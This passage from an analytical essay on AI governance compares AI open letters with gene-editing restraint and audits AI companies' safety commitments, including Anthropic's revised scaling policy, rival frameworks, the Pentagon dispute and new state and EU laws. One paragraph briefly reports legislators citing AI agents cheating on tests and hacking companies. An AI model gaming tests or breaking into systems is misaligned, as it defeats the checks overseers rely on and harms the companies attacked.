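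The 2026 statement, which publicly shames Anthropic, is the closest AI researchers have come to what the Hong Kong summit committee did to He Jiankui. But the committee compared He's experiment with a standard that its members shared, while the statement's signers agree that Anthropic is hypocritical but not on what it should do instead. They include Tegmark, who wants superintelligence prohibited, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Some signers also have competing interests. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, and Dan Hendrycks, who heads the Center for AI Safety, appeared on the 2025 red-lines call as an adviser to xAI.

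The early effects were mixed. Ten days later, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) described a public company worth about $1 trillion that was losing allies who had helped build it. Investors were evidently not very concerned. Shame may work better on researchers, who can choose among several employers, but testing this would require months of data on hiring and resignations.

### What signers and researchers wanted

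People can sign an open letter without expecting it to succeed. In spring 2023 Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at MIT, contacted the first hundred people who had signed the pause letter and interviewed those who agreed. Many did not expect a six-month pause to happen or to achieve much. Relatively few were mainly worried about human extinction. More were worried about how fast Google, OpenAI and Microsoft were competing, and wanted to draw attention to that.

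Tegmark told The Guardian in September 2023 that he had not expected the letter to stop the companies either. But the companies had ignored him by then, which gave him a reason to say so. The students' interviews are better evidence because they took place while a pause was still possible. However, the students interviewed only early signers who were willing to talk, out of more than 30,000 signers, so the interviews can't show how common each motive was.

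Surveys can reach researchers who don't sign open letters. In the autumn of 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, about 15% of those they contacted. They asked which rate of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower rate than the current one, 38% a faster one and 27% the same. If people worried about AI were more likely to respond, support for slowing down was lower in the field as a whole.

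A smaller survey the same year got a very different answer to a conditional question. *Coordinated Pausing* reports that 93% of 51 experts on AI safety and governance agreed that laboratories should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The researchers invited 92 people, about 55% of whom responded, and chose them for their expertise in the subject, which probably selected for concern. Respondents could easily accept a pause in principle while disagreeing about what counts as sufficiently dangerous.

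Both surveys are three years old and give little evidence of what researchers think after the events of 2026. The best recent evidence is the list of *Pacing the Frontier* signers, which is not a random sample. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that even the signers do not all want the same thing. One OpenAI signer wrote that he is "not in favor of stopping", and another raised the possibility of an indefinite ban. On a copy of the list from 28 July, 267 of the 1,134 signers, nearly a quarter, had withheld their names from the public.

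AI researchers who call for a slowdown are still trying to persuade their colleagues, whereas the gene-editing committees wrote down a restriction that most geneticists seem to have accepted at the time, judging by the 2017 survey.

### The same two conditions, ten years apart

The 2025 superintelligence statement has almost the same structure as the 2015 gene-editing statement. Each rules something out until a scientific condition and a social condition are both met.

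| | Gene-editing summit, 2015 | Superintelligence statement, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific condition | Safety and efficacy questions have answers | "Broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable |
| Social condition | "Broad societal consensus" about the proposed use | "Strong public buy-in" |
| Form | A judgment that going ahead would be irresponsible | A call for a prohibition |
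| Who decides that the conditions hold | Nobody named | Nobody named |

"Buy-in" is a more practical condition than "consensus" because a majority can give it and a poll can measure it. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, thezvi noted that the organisers' own polling found that 64% of people agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo. But an AI company could also use polls to claim public support once its products are popular enough, as embryo-editing companies already do.

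The scientific condition is harder to meet than the 2015 condition for gene editing. Egli's laboratory could edit embryos in a dish and count the errors without starting a pregnancy. Researchers can test weaker AI systems, but nobody can observe a superintelligence before one is built, so experts would have to agree on a forecast. A few determined sceptics could prevent a "broad" consensus for decades. Supporters of the ban may be content with that, but Charo objected to such a condition in gene editing, and committees replaced it within fourteen months. If governments adopted the prohibition, they would probably face the same pressure to replace consensus with consultation, and it would be much greater because of the money involved.

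The definition of superintelligence can also be reinterpreted. A company whose model outperforms people at mathematics, programming and medicine can point to another task at which the model still fails and say that it has not built superintelligence. The 2015 committee's limit was easier to define, because a woman either is or is not pregnant with an edited embryo.

### AI and gene editing compared

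| | Heritable gene editing | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| What the texts rule out | Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo | Training beyond GPT-4 (2023), red lines still to be chosen, or superintelligence (2025) |
| Recognising a breach | Clear once somebody tests the child, though a clinic can hide it | Disputed, because experts disagree on how to define and measure the capabilities |
| Cost of entry | A small skilled team and a willing fertility clinic | More than $100 million to train GPT-4, and far more for its successors |
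| Size of the reward | Few medical cases; unproven demand for enhancement | About $1 trillion for the owners of Anthropic alone |
| Gatekeepers | Funders, journals, ethics boards, drug regulators, patent holders | Chip makers, cloud companies, investors and governments |
| Law behind the text | 75 of 106 countries prohibited it in 2020 | No known national ban on building superintelligence |
| Stigma after a breach | Worldwide condemnation, loss of a post, prison | Criticism, with little visible loss of money or customers |

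Cost of entry is the only row that clearly favours restraint in AI. Perhaps a dozen organisations can train the most advanced models, whereas hundreds of laboratories can edit an embryo. But each AI company is more likely to go ahead than each laboratory, because holding back means giving up its main business. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes leaders who think a slowdown may be necessary but cannot risk slowing down alone. In the deterrence model, a reward this large requires very high penalties or almost certain detection, and neither exists at present.

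AI also has no gatekeeper comparable to the NIH in 1970s biology. Most AI developers work for companies that raise their own money and decide when to publish, so rejection by a journal would have little effect on them.

Governments could fill that role and have begun to, although not in response to the letters. In early summer 2026, American officials suspended two Anthropic models for several weeks under export controls and made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, according to Nolan's report in July. These actions restricted who could use finished models but did not stop the companies from training the next ones, which was the concern of the pause letter and the superintelligence statement.

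The difference in stigma may matter most over time. After He Jiankui's announcement, no respectable institution could gain from doing the same. Musk called for a pause and built a competitor within months, and investors and engineers joined him. Others could see that it was acceptable to keep racing and, in the terms of the threshold model, that the first to go ahead were rewarded.

### Two readings of the letters

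The letters can be read as a failure, because nobody paused. Aguirre (2024) came close to this view in *The Pause Letter*, a year after his own institute published the letter, writing that the companies "have not paused" and that "If anything they have sped up". Six months after the letter, Gary Marcus, a psychologist who signed it, complained of "a lot of talk, and lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action" in the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023).

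The other reading is that the letters worked by changing public debate and law. In the same press release, Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, described a "groundswell of alarm" and praised governments' openness. Aguirre listed President Biden's executive order on AI, the British summit and the European Union's AI Act among the events of the year after the letter.

The timing makes that list less impressive. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, two years before the letter. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. ChatGPT had appeared four months before the letter and GPT-4 a week before, and either might have alarmed legislators anyway. Some of the lawmakers also signed the red-lines call, including Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI safety legislation, and Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament. Both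 were working on AI law before they signed, so their signatures are not evidence that the call persuaded them.

The best-documented influence on lawmakers appears in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (September 2026), in which the main sponsors of three state laws took up the employees' call to pace the frontier. The phrase was only weeks old, so they fairly clearly got it from the employees' letter. But they opened with reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking companies, which they called a "warning shot". They may have felt the urgency because of these incidents and taken only the wording from the letter.

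Several kinds of evidence could separate the two readings:

- Drafts of laws from before and after a letter. If it mattered, legislators should have added something it asked for and given it as a reason.
- Polls from the days on either side of a letter, in a period without a major product release or accident. Researchers could also show the letter to a random half of a sample and ask everyone the same questions a month later.
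- Companies' internal schedules. A laboratory may have postponed a training run without announcing it, or started one early because it expected a ban. A lawsuit could bring such records to light, as the insulin patent case did at UCSF.
- Differences between countries. Places where a letter received heavy coverage should have acted sooner than similar places where it did not.

Until somebody collects such evidence, it is reasonable to credit the letters with making the subject respectable and to doubt that they changed what any company trained. *Pacing the Frontier* will be easier to judge than the 2023 letter because its signers asked only that the United States help build a way to verify a slowdown.

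## AI companies' safety commitments: audits and revisions

Unlike most people who signed open letters about AI, the companies that build the most advanced models have made promises about their own work, some to governments and some in policies they publish themselves. Outsiders can check what the companies did afterwards, at least where they acted in public.

### Scoring the White House commitments

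In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on testing, security and public trust. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Nobody set up a way to monitor compliance. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording, and scored 16 companies on each. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations and agreed on 76% of them. The whole team then discussed the rest.

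One indicator comes from a promise to empower "trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with abuse of a product. To earn the point, a company had to identify such a team publicly and indicate in its documents that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection earned it. They had made the team's assessments part of preparing a model for launch, and had authorised the team to use a full range of tools against malicious users. OpenAI had the highest total, 25 out of 30, but got no point here. A zero means that the researchers found too little public evidence, so OpenAI may well have had a powerful team that it never described.

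The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff for evidence, scored 13%. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, and the next eight averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better.

The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. A thief who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. The average score was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Companies have a good reason to keep security details private, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published enough to earn two of the three points, so some disclosure must be possible.

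High scores need to be interpreted as carefully as low ones. Companies averaged 92% for watermarking and similar ways of marking AI-generated content, but half of them made no audio or image models and got the points automatically. All 16 reported what their models can do, which also helps them advertise. The chemical companies in Responsible Care likewise did best on the parts of the code that served their own interests. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company undercut it elsewhere. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms makes some abuse impossible to detect.

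The study used only documents the companies had published by the end of 2024, and most of the commitments did not include a promise to publish anything. It also scored the companies only once. Without scores from before July 2023, nobody can tell how much of what they did they would have done anyway, or whether they have become more or less careful since.

### Later audits

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish a frontier safety framework, meaning a policy on what they will do when their models reach dangerous capabilities. Four more joined later. The deadline was a summit in Paris in February 2025, so this promise is unusually easy to check. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI, counted 12 companies with such frameworks in early 2026. Even if all 12 were signers, eight of the 20 had not published a framework a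 year after the deadline.

In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which inspired the scoring method for the White House commitments, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere score companies out of 100 for what they disclose about their models, including the training data and computing power. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, after the researchers asked companies to prepare reports for them, and then fell to about 40 in 2025. The researchers changed the indicators and the list of companies that year, so the fall partly reflects a different test. Those changes less easily explain the gap between companies in 2025, when IBM got 95 while xAI and the image company Midjourney got 14.

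For its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute asks a panel of outside experts to grade AI companies. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company got better than a D for its plans to control AI that might threaten human survival. The institute campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, and the grades depend on the experts' judgment of what would be adequate. They are a poor measure of whether a company kept its promises, since a company could keep them all and still fail because it promised too little.

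### One policy through nine versions

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. By July 2026 the policy had reached version 3.4. The first version (Anthropic, 2023) adapted the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs, requiring stricter protection against misuse and theft for more capable models. If the company became able to build models that it could not yet protect, it would "pause the scaling" or delay their release. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause.

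| Version | Rule on pausing | What rivals' conduct could change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause training or delay release if safeguards fall behind | Nothing, except in an "extreme emergency" such as a reckless rogue state |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Pause training of models that need stronger security until it is ready | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
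| 3.0, February 2026 | No general duty to pause | Anthropic must delay if it has a clear lead, or if all its close rivals can show that they contain the risk |
| 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | As in 3.0, but Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases | As in 3.0 |

Anthropic at first rejected an exception for rivals, then added one. In 2023 it wrote that it would judge the danger of its models without counting what other companies' models could already do, to avoid a "race to the bottom". Its policy did have an emergency exception, which required the company to consult governments and, as far as possible, explain its decision publicly. A year later, a footnote in version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company lower its safeguards because of an ordinary competitor, on the grounds that its own models would then add little to the risk. If it did so,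 Anthropic would have to acknowledge how dangerous AI had become, including its own, and press the US government to act.

With the 2024 revision, Anthropic also listed four ways it had fallen short of the first version. For example, one round of tests had finished three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. The company judged that none of this had added much risk. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, because the short interval had led to rushed work. The breaches were small, and outsiders know about them because Anthropic reported them.

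Two changes in 2025 removed obligations just before they would have become difficult to meet. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define the tests for the fourth safety level before training any model that needed the third. It dropped this promise in March 2025. In May, it activated the third level's protections and narrowed that level's security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, meaning skilled employees who might steal a model. According to the changelog, reproduced in the July 2026 version, Anthropic made the first change because dangerous capabilities do not come in neat levels, and the second because the threats in question did not depend on theft by a few employees. Both reasons are plausible, but in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewrite, gave a less flattering reason for the second change: protecting the models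 from such employees would have been unrealistic in the time available.

### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the promise to pause and moved the strictest safeguards into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic does not promise to follow those recommendations alone. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *TIME* that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as Futurism reported.

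In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. The first was that the danger thresholds had turned out to be unclear. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are already available by the time such studies finish.

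Politics was another reason. Anthropic had hoped that a company crossing a threshold could show governments its evidence and persuade them to act, but governments had become more interested in competitiveness and growth. Finally, some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research organisation RAND described a security standard that could stop the most capable states from stealing a model, and judged that nobody could yet meet it.

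Anthropic's leaders thought that its models had a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the models from state-backed thieves by then without a pause that might last for years. He argued that the people deciding whether a model had crossed a threshold would therefore have known that a "yes" might halt the company's main business. Williams and Freund likewise argue that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare its models dangerous.

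Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the pause with Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. In the Risk Reports, due every three to six months, the company assesses the overall danger of its models and explains why it is going ahead. The Roadmap sets public goals for security and other safeguards, and Anthropic calls these goals ambitious but not binding. Independent experts must review a Risk Report only if it covers a model that can dramatically speed up AI research and the public version leaves out important information.

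Anthropic's remaining duty to delay applies only if it has a clear lead or strong evidence that all its close rivals contain the risk. Suppose Anthropic is about to build such a model at the same time as two rivals, one careful and one careless. If Anthropic has no clear lead, the careless rival is enough to cancel the duty, and Anthropic may go ahead. Anthropic decides whether the evidence about its rivals is strong enough. If its argument depends on how dangerous the other companies' models are, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the policy, must approve the report.

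Later versions tightened some commitments and loosened others. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July it stopped giving nearly all staff the complete Risk Reports and instead promised them to at least 200 employees, citing the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth. It also chose the more permissive reading of an unclear point in its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic will not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools are greatly speeding up the work but overall progress is no faster than before because other sources of progress are declining.

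### A broken promise or an honest correction

Williams and Freund at first disliked the new policy but came to view it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think that openly dropping a commitment is better than keeping one that nobody will follow. They also point out that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. But they expect the change to make the company more likely to release a model that poses an unacceptable risk, and they worry that others will use it as an excuse. Anthropic also sets its own goals and, for the most part, judges its own progress.

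Critics also argue that if, as Anthropic reasons, no developer can be careful alone, then regulation is the only remedy, and the company should be campaigning for it harder than it has.

Other critics think that Anthropic broke its word. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, collects their evidence. In 2023 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, scolded a sceptic online for missing the pause commitment, which he said was "very clear" and in bold type on the second page. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound Anthropic even if it later wanted to change course. In the LessWrong discussion of Karnofsky's post, one commenter wrote that people had chosen careers because of the promise. Another was astonished that so few participants had mentioned how rich the company's leaders stood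 to become when it sold shares.

Karnofsky answers that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that he has seen few specific cases of anyone relying on it. He accepts that the company is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Hubinger maintains that he was only describing the text. Even Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wants the company held accountable for making the promise.

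The 2023 wording supports the critics. It allowed changes with the board's approval, but Anthropic expected most of them to be "incremental", and removing the commitment to pause was more than a small adjustment. However, Anthropic made the change openly and in advance. It was a revision rather than a breach, as there is no known case in which Anthropic should have paused under the old rules but carried on.

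Whether the revision was justified depends on whether Anthropic had first learned something new about the risk. It had learned that its tests were inconclusive, which is a good reason to redesign them but not evidence that the danger is smaller. Under version 2.0, inconclusive tests were supposed to lead to more caution, because the company had to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it.

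Anthropic had already considered a form of the argument about rivals in 2023, and had refused to let other companies' dangerous models excuse its own. In Version 3.0, it acknowledges that the situation it describes, in which a careful company stops and careless ones take the lead, "has not yet arisen". Karnofsky wrote that the lack of regulation was not a recent discovery. By this test, dropping the pause counts mostly as erosion.

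A better defence of revising a commitment is that a company might learn that a rule does not reduce the risk at all. If pausing alone only hands the lead to careless developers, keeping a promise to pause protects nobody. But no leading company has tried pausing alone, so there is no record of how the others would respond. In Gan's model of three racing companies, when one slows down, the other two also slow down, but by less. That would be a disappointing result for a company that had sacrificed a lot to pause, but it is still better than no slowdown at all.

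### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind reserve for themselves

Anthropic's main competitors also had exceptions in their commitments before 2026. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the protocols in its Frontier Safety Framework might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. This gives the company wide discretion over whether to adopt them, because some developer will nearly always lack similar protocols.

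The exception in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 is narrower than Anthropic's 2024 footnote. It applies only after another company has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, then announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's footnote could apply before a rival had released anything, but it also committed Anthropic to press for regulation, which OpenAI did not promise to do.

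Each of the three companies decides for itself whether its condition holds, so a single careless release by a fourth could lead all three to loosen their policies at once.

These exceptions are also hard to reconcile with each company's promise in Seoul "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below its threshold. The Seoul text contains no exception for competitors, but it lets each company set its own thresholds, so a company can keep the promise by raising them.

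### The limits on military use

Anthropic has kept a different kind of promise despite serious consequences. In July 2025 it signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. In later negotiations it wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude, its AI model, for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. The talks failed, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The label restricts the military's use of Claude and contractors' use of it in their work for the Pentagon, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

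The department had relied on two separate laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the judge considered it unconstitutional retaliation for the company's statements. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority as finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion.

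*Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026) summarises the government's central argument that the military need not depend on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. This is a serious point, because a commander cannot easily plan around a tool whose maker may object to the mission. It is enough to show that the Pentagon need not buy Claude. It is a weaker reason for limiting what contractors may use, although a contractor's system can fail the military as badly as one of its own.

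On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports a broader warning that other American companies could be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed pro-executive decisions in three major cases since 2018.

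In the same year, Anthropic gave up one commitment under pressure and kept another. Money may be part of the explanation, since the Pentagon contract was small for a company of Anthropic's size, while a long pause would have stopped its main business. But the limits on military use were also much easier to keep. They were specific, and Anthropic did not need an uncertain test to know whether a customer was asking to cross them. The pause depended on a future measurement that the company turned out to be unable to make.

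Thezvi has more hope for a company that takes a stand now than for one that promises to do so later.

The dispute also reverses the usual enforcement problem, because a government penalised a company for keeping its limits. Any competitor that wants Pentagon contracts can see that it might be penalised for a similar refusal. Google had already dropped its principle against weapons work in 2025.

### From company policies to law

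Legislators have drawn on the voluntary frameworks, which is the frameworks' one success that does not depend on the companies' willpower. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version of its own, and that these policies helped to shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic has an interest in making this claim, but Williams and Freund also describe the frameworks as a foundation for those laws.

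| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Main duties for the largest developers | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents, normally within 15 days | Similar, but report incidents within 72 hours | Assess and reduce severe risks; report serious incidents |
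| Who enforces it | State attorney general | State attorney general, with a new oversight office | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Before California's law took effect in 2026, a developer that ignored its own framework risked only embarrassment. Now the attorney general can sue it for not following the framework, or for making materially false statements about how it manages catastrophic risks. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. Engineers at large AI companies in California now have an office to write to, which He Jiankui's confidants did not have.

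The content of the promises remains voluntary. A company covered by SB 53 has to publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, but it chooses its own thresholds and decides what it will do if it reaches them. It can also weaken the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state can therefore punish a company for breaking its framework, but not for revising it in this way. So far, frontier AI companies' revisions have loosened their commitments more than they have tightened them.

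Making a framework binding may encourage companies to promise less in it. Anthropic covers its legal duties in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. This is sensible for a company that wants to set ambitious goals without risking a lawsuit when it misses one, but the promises the public has heard most about may not be the ones a court would enforce.

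A $1 million fine under the American state laws will not deter a developer that expects to gain billions by releasing a model early. These laws are more likely to work through disclosure, by giving journalists, investors and employees something definite to compare with the company's conduct. The European penalty is much larger, since 3% of turnover is €1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of €50 billion.

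In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act than the one that became law. It prohibited developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments before signing the act. The final law is much closer to California's and does not contain that prohibition.

The EU's code of practice comes closest to preserving the old pause. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta refused, but a company that does not sign must show the AI Office some other way of meeting the AI Act's requirements. Companies that sign the safety chapter, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did, agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its severe risks acceptable. They write the criteria for "acceptable" themselves, but must give them to a regulator that can ask questions, demand changes and impose fines. A company that wanted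 to relax its criteria because of its rivals would therefore have to persuade the regulator as well as its own board.
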